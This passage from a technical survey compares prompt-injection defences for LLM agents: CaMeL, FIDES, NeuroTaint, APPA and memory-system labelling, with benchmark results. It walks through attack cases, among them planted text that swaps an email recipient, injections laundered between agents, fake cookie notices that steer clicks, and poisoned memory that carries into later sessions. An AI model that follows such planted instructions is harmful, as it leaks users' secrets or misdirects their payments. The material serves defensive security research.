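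Information can still leak in one way even if τ is perfectly preserved. Suppose the user has asked the planner to check its notes every morning and email a contractor to say whether anything is pending. On Monday the planner has the quarantined model check whether the salary is above 100,000, opens the answer, and writes a reminder only if it is yes. The reminder is secret. If it exists on Tuesday, the list of notes is secret too, and the policy blocks the email. If it doesn't, no label changed on Monday, so the empty list is public and the email goes out. A contractor who knows the routine therefore learns that the salary is at most 100,000 if the email arrives, and higher if it doesn't.

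The operator can close this leak by marking the whole notes folder as secret in advance, even if it is empty. The list of notes is then always secret, so the contractor's morning email never goes out, even when the folder contains only a reminder to buy coffee.

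## CaMeL, which fixes the plan before reading untrusted data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design whose name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Unlike the FIDES planner, which picks one tool call at a time, CaMeL has a language model write the whole task as a short program before the agent opens any email or file. Ordinary code then runs the program, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step.

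The fixed program still protects the Monday-and-Tuesday assistant after the note has lost its label. It limits which tools Tuesday's session can call but not what the session passes to them, and the protection fails if Tuesday's planner reads the note.

### The gap in the dual-LLM pattern

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, the split between planner and quarantined model that FIDES also uses. Simon Willison proposed the pattern in April 2023. In his version, the planner, which he calls the privileged model, never reads untrusted text and refers to the quarantined model's answers only by name.

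Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the two facts, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can change those steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a planted sentence can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the plan as written but sends the document to the attacker.

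This happens because the address comes from the data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) gives a contrasting case, in which a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to a named boss. The plan already contains the boss's address, so a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the body of the message but not its recipient. If the plan leaves a tool argument to be filled in later, that argument needs another defence.

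### From request to program

The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models write it well. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that their version has no user-defined or recursive functions. The program has to handle results that the model will never see, so each tool description must include the tool's output format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these formats to two benchmarks before CaMeL could do reasonably well on them.

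A custom interpreter then runs the program. It calls the tools and also calls the quarantined model as a function, with a required output type such as an email address. All results stay in the program's variables. Because the quarantined model only extracts facts, it can be smaller than the planner, and Willison points out that it could even run on the user's own machine. The company hosting the planner would then never receive the user's emails.

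The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They are labels in the sense used so far, with sources for integrity and readers for confidentiality. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities. The function allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

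CaMeL labels each variable separately, so an untrusted email does not taint later calls that don't use it. Unlike the planner in FIDES, CaMeL's planner cannot read the email, so the email can affect the run only by filling in an argument or deciding a condition that the program already contains.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can trick a user into entering a malicious request, for instance through phishing. They propose screening requests first, which would make the attack less likely to succeed but would not rule it out.

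### Bob's document, line by line

A program for the request about Bob could look like this:

```
1. notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
2. address  = query_quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", notes, output=EmailStr)
3. title    = query_quarantined_llm("Which document did Bob want?", notes, output=str)
4. document = fetch_file(title)
5. send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to list their own address as Bob's new one. In line 2, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. It is well-formed, so it passes the type check, and the interpreter records that it came from the notes. Lines 3 and 4 run normally.

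The interpreter catches the attack at line 5, when it runs the policy for `send_email`. Willison describes a policy that requires the user to approve any recipient who isn't at a known, trusted address. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one that forbids sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The attacker's address fails both. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the capabilities block.

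Bob's real address comes from the same notes, however, so it has the same sources as the attacker's. A policy that checked only sources would block both. To allow Bob's address, the policy needs a contact list that includes him or a document that names him as a reader. If Bob is a new client, it may have neither. The interpreter can then only show the user the address and ask for approval, so the defence depends on the user noticing if the address is wrong.

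The attacker could also change the name of the document instead of the address. Bob would then receive the wrong file, and the policy on readers would prevent this only if Bob wasn't allowed to read that file.

### What a fixed program guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that every run follows a program shaped only by trusted information. This is weaker than noninterference for integrity because untrusted data can still determine which branch runs. For example, if a program creates a calendar event when an email proposes a meeting, changing the email can change the action.

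The protection CaMeL gets from fixing the plan depends on the program the planner writes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a banking task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two attacked runs with the policies switched off, the planner wrote a program with one branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could call any of them, and the injections succeeded even though the program never changed.

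CaMeL's policies on who may read data are meant to protect secrets, but CaMeL has no proof of noninterference. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in its flow tracking, one through branches that a program skips and the other through the loop that retries failed programs.

### Results on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in the original evaluation, but they cite an unrelated paper for the figure. Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in that evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said to pay. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this outside the attacks CaMeL should stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

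Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with and without policy checks. They ran each task three times without an attack. For the attacked runs, they paired the tasks with nine injections, but not all of these runs finished.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
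| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Switching on the checks cut the completion rate from about 70% to 37.5%. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, but the drop is large and appears with both models. But the checks also stopped the few injections that the fixed program had let through. Few got through because, in 97 of the 144 task-injection pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that no sensible program for the user's task would use.

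*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival defence and reports results from running CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw completed 59, and four attacks succeeded against it. Some of CaMeL's failures may come from the adapter, which a rival's developers have little reason to tune. Still, Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from another group, in which CaMeL with its policies on completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. The 67% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a new user of CaMeL should expect.

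CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had helped design CaMeL, tested it with its policies turned off on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

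Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how often attacks succeeded. Without a defence, injections succeeded in 36.1% of runs against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. They warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have broken every frontier model tested in a large public competition. AgentDojo's fixed attacks can no longer be used to measure how much protection CaMeL adds to a model like GPT-5.5.

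CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *Kairos* (2026) attributes almost the same figures to CaMeL's designers, so the two papers' figures may not be independent measurements.

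### Objections and replies

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, as Debenedetti and colleagues concede. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of tools. They recommend a shared rule language with reusable parts, which would remove only some of the work.

Nikolaou and colleagues add that a policy checks only the current tool call, so it can't naturally express a rule such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must close or escalate the ticket before finishing". Because CaMeL's plan is complete before any of it runs, their system, CaMeLoT, can check the whole plan in advance. It translates the program into a finite set of states, checks every path through them against such rules, and returns any violation to the planner for repair. It simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. A planner that decides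 one step at a time produces no complete plan to check.

Users become less attentive the more often a policy requires their approval. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller propose asking for approval only for actions that change something, and requiring stronger approval for irreversible ones. Garby and colleagues instead let the planner in their agent, Randori, endorse selected data in the program it writes, before it reads any untrusted text. Using GPT-5.2 and with its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs.

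Advance endorsement still let attacks succeed in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both were on a task in which the user tells the agent to pay as a file instructs and the attacker has rewritten the file. Without endorsement, the agent is safe from this attack but can't do the task. Someone or something has to decide whether to trust the file, and endorsement moves that decision from a tired user to a model that hasn't seen the file.

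CaMeL has more difficulty with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a program too early. In some, the agent requested data for one date range and received data for a neighbouring one, and the program continued because it had no check for this. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of dynamic tasks on which CaMeL's utility was zero.

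The usual reply is to write more branches in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of unrestricted frontier models, even though the planner never saw the screen. But extra branches help only when the planner can guess what might happen. If the steps are listed in the untrusted text, as with the request "do what this file says", the planner has to leave the task undone or write a program that lets the file decide what the agent does.

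False content can also mislead an agent without changing its program. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering when the false content determines which branch of the program runs. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The program includes a routine step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks on the fake one and lands on the attacker's site. A policy can judge a call to `send_email` by its recipient, but the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, then built attacks to get around both defenses. Even where policies work well, a poisoned document can lead the agent to give the user a false summary, which the user may act on.

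### Adoption

The security writer Bruce Schneier called CaMeL an important advance soon after its release, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025). An SC Media contributor from the security company Sophos, writing after April 2026, found no production-grade version of CaMeL and no use of it in mainstream agents such as Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The extensions that researchers published in September and October 2026 build on CaMeL's research code.

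### Monday's note under CaMeL

On Monday, the program reads the outsider's email and the salary file, has the quarantined model draft a note from both, and saves the note to disk. While the program runs, the note's capabilities record both sources and restrict its readers to people who may see the salary. The interpreter attaches these capabilities to a variable, and none of the accounts of CaMeL cited here describes a way to keep them after the program ends. Jiang and colleagues class CaMeL as a defence that works while an agent carries out a task, and built PerMIT to protect what an agent remembers between tasks. *MemLineage* (2026) describes the same limit in FIDES.

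If nothing saves the capabilities, Tuesday's program reads the note through an ordinary file tool, which labels the note as it would any other file.

The outsider can't add a tool call, whatever label the note has. Tuesday's planner writes its program from the user's new request, without the note in its context, so it can't follow instructions in the note. In FIDES, a note that had lost its label would go straight into the planner's conversation.

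The arguments are less safe. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice described in Monday's note, and the account number in that note came from the outsider's email. If the file tool marks everything it reads as untrusted, as the one in Randori does, a policy on payments can stop the transfer or ask the user. That policy would also stop a payment to an account number that the user dictated on Monday. If the tool marks files on the user's disk as trusted, the money goes to the attacker.

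CaMeL has the same problem with the salary as FIDES without its saved labels. The file tool must either treat every note as secret or risk leaking the salary. For example, a tool that takes the list of allowed readers from the folder's sharing settings could release the salary to everyone who shares the folder. A missing reminder can also still leak information.

The protection against added tool calls is also hard to keep in practice, because people want notes to influence plans. If the user says "finish what we started yesterday", a planner that can't read the note lacks the information to plan the task. If a developer solves this by pasting the note into Tuesday's request, the planner again receives the outsider's words as if the user had written them, as in the first section.

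Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated almost exactly this failure between agents. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies off, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database held a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data from the second and included a summary of it in its message to the third. The third agent's planner treated that message as its user's request and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent had run its own program correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and a note pasted from Monday's session into Tuesday's would have the same effect. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks on separately protected agents succeeded in 0.2% of attacked runs, all through boundary laundering.

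Their repair, multi-CaMeL, keeps all tool output out of the messages agents send each other. Those values are sent separately, with their capabilities attached, and the receiving planner sees only the values' names. Multi-CaMeL stopped all the attacks in their tests but reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points. They leave shared memory to future work and warn that history kept between calls may contain untrusted text. For the assistant, their rule would require the storage system to save the note's capabilities and keep its text away from Tuesday's planner.

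The rule would still allow a reminder if Monday's planner writes its full text into the program, because that text doesn't depend on any tool output. Like the trusted note in the first section, the reminder could carry a signal from Monday's model to Tuesday's.

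## NeuroTaint and APPA, two responses to labels that spread too far

FIDES and CaMeL slow the spread of labels by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. When a task requires the planner to read that text, label creep begins, and the policy starts blocking calls unrelated to the text. Two recent systems address this problem. NeuroTaint estimates which inputs actually influenced an action, while APPA keeps the cautious labels and offers a blocked agent approved ways to continue.

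### One web page and ten steps

Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a delivery. The assistant's basic planner reads every tool result, and its policy permits consequential actions only while the conversation is trusted.

| Step | Action | Conversation before the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the user's order | trusted | runs |
| 2 | Open the supplier's web page to find its opening hours | trusted | runs |
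| 3 | Read the company's price list | untrusted | runs |
| 4 | Add up the cost | untrusted | runs |
| 5 | Book a van | untrusted | refused |
| 6 | Read the budget | untrusted | runs |
| 7 | Pay the deposit | untrusted | refused |
| 8 | Read the calendar | untrusted | runs |
| 9 | Enter the delivery in the calendar | untrusted | refused |
| 10 | Email the warehouse | untrusted | refused |

Only the calendar entry uses the opening hours, so if the page is harmless, the refusals in steps 5, 7 and 10 protect nobody. But the program can't determine whether the page is harmless, and if a planted sentence had changed the account number in step 7, the refusal would have saved the user's money. FIDES would avoid most of these refusals by hiding the page in a variable, as long as the planner never had to open it.

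*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing technique "flow arithmetic", meaning rules that compute an output's label from the labels of its inputs. These rules are easy to write for ordinary code. If a program computes `c = a + b`, then `c` depends only on `a` and `b`. A language model has no such line to inspect, so its output has to carry the labels of everything it read. The paper points out that every piece of data then ends up with the label "everything", which defeats the purpose of tracking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by many of the same researchers, still lists the problem as open.

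Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that further reading can't undo the damage. They write a label as (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When a conversation labelled (R, t) takes in a result labelled (R′, t′), its new label is

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

This is the join from the first section, although Kravchenko and colleagues order labels in the opposite direction and call it a meet. The set of readers can only shrink and the trust level can only fall, so a call that the label blocks stays blocked however many further reads follow. With U possible readers and T levels of trust, the label can fall at most U + T − 1 times, but in the delivery task a single fall blocks four calls.

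### Tracking only the inputs that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a model's output only the labels of the inputs that seem to have influenced it. If the supplier's page had no influence on the van booking, the booking would stay trusted. Shim and colleagues object that the scheme computes labels without enforcing any policy. Kravchenko and colleagues see it as complementary to their own work, because a sound version could supply APPA with tighter labels.

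*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole runs. Its system, NeuroTaint, analyses an agent's log after the run and reports which untrusted sources influenced which consequential calls, but doesn't block anything. The log includes the prompts, the model's written reasoning, tool calls and memory operations. A policy file lists the sources (tools such as web search, whose results may contain an attacker's text) and the sinks (tools such as email, which can do harm).

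For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint gathers the sources that could have reached it and looks for their content in the call's arguments. It runs four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. While the agent is running, NeuroTaint appends a unique random string to each source's result. If the string turns up in the arguments, the model has copied it from that source.
2. NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that the source and an argument share, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a flow.
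3. To catch paraphrases, a small model turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning. A cosine similarity of at least 0.60 counts as a flow, but text retrieved from memory has to reach 0.85.
4. A planted sentence may have little effect on the vector of a long page. NeuroTaint therefore also splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the argument.

These tests can't detect a source that only influenced a decision. Suppose an email says that the archive team must receive every customer message, and the assistant looks up the team's address and forwards an ordinary complaint. The forwarded text has nothing in common with the email, but the assistant wouldn't have sent it without the email. If the four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a judge model the agent's history and a copy in which a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found",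 replaces the source. The judge predicts whether the agent would still have made the call with the placeholder. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. The judge also outputs a confidence score, but nobody has calibrated these scores.

### Missed flows and false alarms

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench because they knew of no other benchmark that labels flows from sources to sinks. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half with a flow and half without. GPT-4.1-mini ran each scenario five times, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged at least three of the runs. They used a FIDES-based system as the baseline.

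| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: scattered fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Flow: text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: steered decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| No flow, but source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
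| No flow: other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while the baseline missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint also flagged every scenario in which the source and the sink merely shared a topic. This matters for label creep because what an agent reads and what it does usually share a topic. In the delivery task, the email to the warehouse would resemble the supplier's page even if the page had not influenced it.

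We can learn little from the comparison about FIDES as Costa and colleagues published it, because the baseline works differently. In the published algorithm, everything the planner writes after reading an untrusted page is labelled untrusted, so the label also covers any decision the page influences within that session. The baseline looks for known paths from source tools to sink tools. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same.

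TaintBench's labels record the flows each scenario is meant to produce, so an agent that resists an attack can count as a miss for the detector. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint detected only 54.7% of the intended flows. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to attacks that the stronger model stopped before they reached a sink. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mark NeuroTaint as not yet peer reviewed. They consider taint tracking still difficult when agents summarise, paraphrase or consolidate memories.

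### Why an estimate can't carry the guarantee

NeuroTaint's miss rate of 6.5% is low for an auditor, but it would be more serious if an operator used the verdicts to remove labels before a policy check, because any missed flow could then lead the policy to allow a call it should block. An attacker can also look for cases that the detector misses. NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so if an attacker plants the same instruction on two pages, neutralising either page leaves the other to trigger the call, and the judge may clear both.

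Even a perfect judge would miss some leaks, because it compares the real run with only one alternative. Take the assistant from the first section that writes "Thursday works" if a salary is above 100,000 and "Friday works" otherwise. Suppose the salary is 90,000 and the assistant also writes "Friday works" when the salary file is missing. The judge correctly predicts that replacing the file with the placeholder would not change the message, so NeuroTaint reports no influence. The recipient still learns that the salary is at most 100,000. Noninterference requires the message to be the same for every possible salary, and a cautious label accounts for all of them without any tests.

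NeuroTaint also starts its analysis only when the agent calls a sink, so it has nothing to analyse if a planted sentence persuades the assistant *not* to send a fraud warning.

These gaps matter less for NeuroTaint's intended job, helping people trace a bad action to its source. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per unit of execution and doesn't slow the agent down. Cai and colleagues also had a second model review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint flagged and decide which were unsafe. In that role, Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight real flows.

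### Labels that measure how much

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each input. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, which measures leaks in bits. A message with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits, so a message that says either "Thursday works" or "Friday works" reveals at most one bit about the salary. A policy could allow that message but block one that might reveal twenty bits.

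However, a low average can hide a serious leak. Suppose only one salary in a hundred is above 100,000. The message then carries about 0.08 bits on average, but whenever "Thursday works" arrives, the recipient learns that this employee is in the top 1%. Small leaks also add up over many messages. For integrity, even one bit may be too much, because it is enough to decide whether a payment goes out. The output types in FIDES at least put a hard limit on how much information each answer can carry, because code enforces them, while a graded label estimated from a model's behaviour does not.

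The same paper proposes two other directions. One is to remove or alter inputs and measure how the distribution of the agent's actions changes, which would be more thorough than NeuroTaint's single comparison. The other is to study the model's internals closely enough to build an algorithm that stands in for the model, then track labels through that algorithm. The paper presents all three directions as research proposals rather than solutions to label propagation.

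### APPA's contracts, log and partial labels

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) keeps the cautious join and focuses on what an agent can do after a refusal. Each tool has a contract that states what label its result will have, what the call requires, and which events to record if it succeeds. Before a call, APPA joins the declared label with the conversation's label and checks the combined label against the policy. After the call, it checks the actual output before the model sees it.

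The early check matters for tools that read and send in one step. One of the test tasks has a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to outside lawyers. A check of only the conversation's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call, because the lawyers aren't among the ledger's permitted readers.

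Labels can't express rules about order or repetition, so APPA also keeps a log of completed events. A contract can require that an event has already happened, such as legal clearance before contract terms go out, or that one has not, so that an announcement goes out only once. The log contains only events that tools report as successful, so if an email goes out but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may send it again.

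Many companies have tools that nobody has annotated. APPA gives the results of these tools a partial label, which lists the known restrictions and the sources whose labels are unknown. The agent can keep working with the data until a policy check needs a missing label. APPA then runs a "cast", a function registered in advance that assigns a label to the source, within a preset limit on how permissive that label may be. If no cast applies, APPA refuses the tool call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that partial labels never allow a call that complete annotation would refuse. The proof assumes that every cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one, and a faulty cast can leak a secret.

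### How a blocked agent continues

When APPA refuses a call, it searches the options that the deployment has registered and tells the agent which of them would help.

| Option | What happens | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | The agent completes a missing step, such as logging a clearance | The event log |
| Ruling | A person, rule or model with the authority to do so approves this exact call | Nothing beyond this call |
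| Transformation | Registered code removes restricted content or supplies a missing label | The label of that piece of data |
| Child branch | A temporary copy of the agent does the risky reading | Nothing in the main conversation until an answer returns |

To use a child branch, the assistant has to start it before reading the data. In step 2 of the delivery task, APPA notifies the assistant that opening the supplier's page will lower its label. The assistant can accept the lower label or start a child, which inherits the conversation and its label. Before the child opens the page, the parent can fix the form of the answer, here two times of day. An answer with a fixed form may contain booleans, bounded numbers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text.

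Even when the answer has a fixed form, an instruction on the page can make the child return the wrong hours, so the deployer has to decide in advance whether to trust such answers. If the deployer trusts them, the parent stays trusted and all four blocked calls can run, with the page influencing them only through the two times. If not, the parent becomes untrusted when it accepts the answer, and the assistant needs a separate ruling for each of the four calls.

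Much of this recovery is therefore endorsement or declassification, restricted to a narrow answer or a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that every exception has a specific approval in the log and gives no authority to later calls, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. The proof assumes that the contracts and the enforcement code are correct. They say they don't prove noninterference for agents in general.

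### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing benchmark with 24 tasks on memory poisoning, hijacking and data theft. Bench-Corp, which they wrote, has 20 multi-step office tasks. Half the runs used a system prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data. The table pools results from all models and prompts.

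| Agent | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 90.0% | 32.6% | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| FIDES, label checks only | 66.4% | 14.4% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| FIDES, with hidden variables | 47.4% | 8.6% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| APPA | 70.8% | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. These runs repeat only 44 tasks with prepared attacks, so the result doesn't show how well APPA would resist an attacker who adapts to it. APPA barely reduced task performance on Bench-Corp but reduced it by about 19 percentage points on AgentThreatBench.

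The FIDES results on Bench-Corp are weak evidence against FIDES. Attacks on FIDES succeeded about as often as attacks on an unrestricted agent. However, Kravchenko and colleagues chose the FIDES policies, which had no rules for exact recipients, the order of steps, one-time releases or outside approval, and Bench-Corp tests exactly those rules.

Another test, with GPT-5.6 Luna, gives better evidence that the recovery options help. On Bench-Corp, the full system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so they differed only in how often a blocked agent found a safe way to finish.

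Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of its injections in 160 unprotected runs. They add that its tasks usually end soon after the agent reads the untrusted text, so there are no later steps where a clean label would be useful.

### Monday's note under both responses

On Monday the assistant writes a note based on the outsider's email and the salary file. On Tuesday its planner reads the note, and the user then dictates a lunch order for the assistant to email to a caterer. If the note has kept its label, cautious tracking marks the conversation as untrusted and secret, and the policy needlessly blocks the order. The policy would also block, with good reason, an email that revealed the salary or one that the outsider's text had prompted.

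NeuroTaint saves its labels with the stored text and reloads its record of sources when the next session starts, so it can connect Tuesday's emails to what the assistant read on Monday if the policy file lists the salary file as a source. It would probably clear the lunch order and flag the other two emails, but only after they had gone out. If an operator used its verdicts to decide which calls to allow, Tuesday's session would send the order, as it should, but it would also send the salary whenever NeuroTaint missed the connection. The stricter similarity threshold for text from memory makes such misses more likely when the assistant has reworded the note. On Mem0, a memory system in TaintBench, NeuroTaint missed three of ten flows, its worst result on any framework.

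APPA's label belongs to a single run, and Kravchenko and colleagues describe no way to carry it into the next. What happens on Tuesday depends on the contract for the tool that reads notes:

- If the contract marks notes as untrusted and restricts their readers, the assistant can read the note in a child branch and send the lunch order from the main conversation. APPA correctly allows the order and refuses the other two emails unless someone with authority approves them.
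- If the tool has no contract and no cast applies, the note's label is unknown. Once the planner has read the note, APPA blocks all three emails.
- If the contract marks notes as trusted and public, APPA wrongly allows the two harmful emails.

A deployer could also stop the problem on Monday by preventing the assistant from saving the note. The policy in the AgentThreatBench tests required trusted data for any write to memory, so an assistant with the outsider's email in its conversation couldn't have saved the note. None of the protected runs on the memory tasks wrote anything to memory, so the tests don't show how APPA handles a stored note.

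The two systems also differ when there is no reminder, in which case Tuesday's email to the contractor can reveal that the salary is at most 100,000. NeuroTaint has no stored text to trace, so it reports nothing. APPA refuses the email if a contract gives an empty list of notes the same label as a full one. But if the deployer allows a child branch to answer "is anything pending?" with a boolean that outsiders may read, the contractor still learns whether the salary is above 100,000.

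## Memory-poisoning experiments and what crosses between sessions

The assistant in the running example writes one note and reads it back. Many agents instead have a memory system that automatically saves material from each session, then retrieves whatever seems relevant to the next request and adds it to the model's context. An outsider whose text gets into that memory can influence sessions that start long after the operator has wiped the sandbox. Researchers call this memory poisoning, and in 2026 several groups measured how often it works. One of them also tested a memory that keeps the labels on what it stores.

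### How an agent's memory works

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows planted text from one session to the next, describe memory systems with two equations. Let τₜ be the record of session t, xₜ the user's request in that session, and Mₜ the memory once the session is over. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

U updates the memory when a session ends. Before session t begins, ρ uses the new request xₜ to retrieve context cₜ from the memory, and the agent reads both. If Monday is session 1, Tuesday's context is c₂ = ρ(U(M₀, τ₁), x₂). Wiping the sandbox destroys τ₁, but only after U has used it to update the memory.

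Yang and colleagues tested five systems that differ mainly in what U stores. Mem0 extracts short facts. A-MEM saves a note on each session and links it to related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of facts about people and things. Letta keeps a small core memory that the agent always sees, plus archives that the agent searches. Memora stores facts with links back to the sessions they came from. Retrieval mostly works by searching for the entries that best match the request, up to a fixed number.

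An agent may save something to memory without being asked. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a write can start. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or a standing rule from its developer to keep whatever seems important. It may also summarize a long conversation because its context window is filling up, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Text in an email or web page can exploit any of the four.

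### Where a label can get lost

Under the rules in the first section, a memory entry should carry the join of the labels on everything U read to write it, including older entries. The retrieved context should carry the join of the labels on its entries. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where entries came from, and a designer who adds one has to preserve that information through several steps.

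**Summarising.** U is often a language model that rewrites a session in a few sentences and loses details. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document with payment instructions valid until 30 June. The memory keeps the instructions but omits the date, so in July the agent pays an obsolete account. A label that exists only as words in the text, such as "according to an outside email", can be lost in the same way.

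Mem0 compares new facts with old ones and merges them, resolving contradictions. If the user dictated a supplier's address last week and an outsider's email now gives a different one, the merged entry must be labeled untrusted. If the system updates the text but keeps the old label, it will treat the outsider's address as if it came from the user.

MemoryDojo leaves the retrieved context out of the record it passes to U, so that old memories aren't copied repeatedly. The record still includes the agent's actions, which the retrieved text may have prompted, so a label computed only from the sources visible in the record would be too permissive.

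In one Memora run, the retrieval search returned no poisoned entry, but a harmless fact in the results was linked to the poisoned session, and the system added that session to the context. A check on the search results alone would have missed the poisoned session. Because the number of results is limited, one entry can also push out another, so a missing entry can carry information, just as the missing reminder does.

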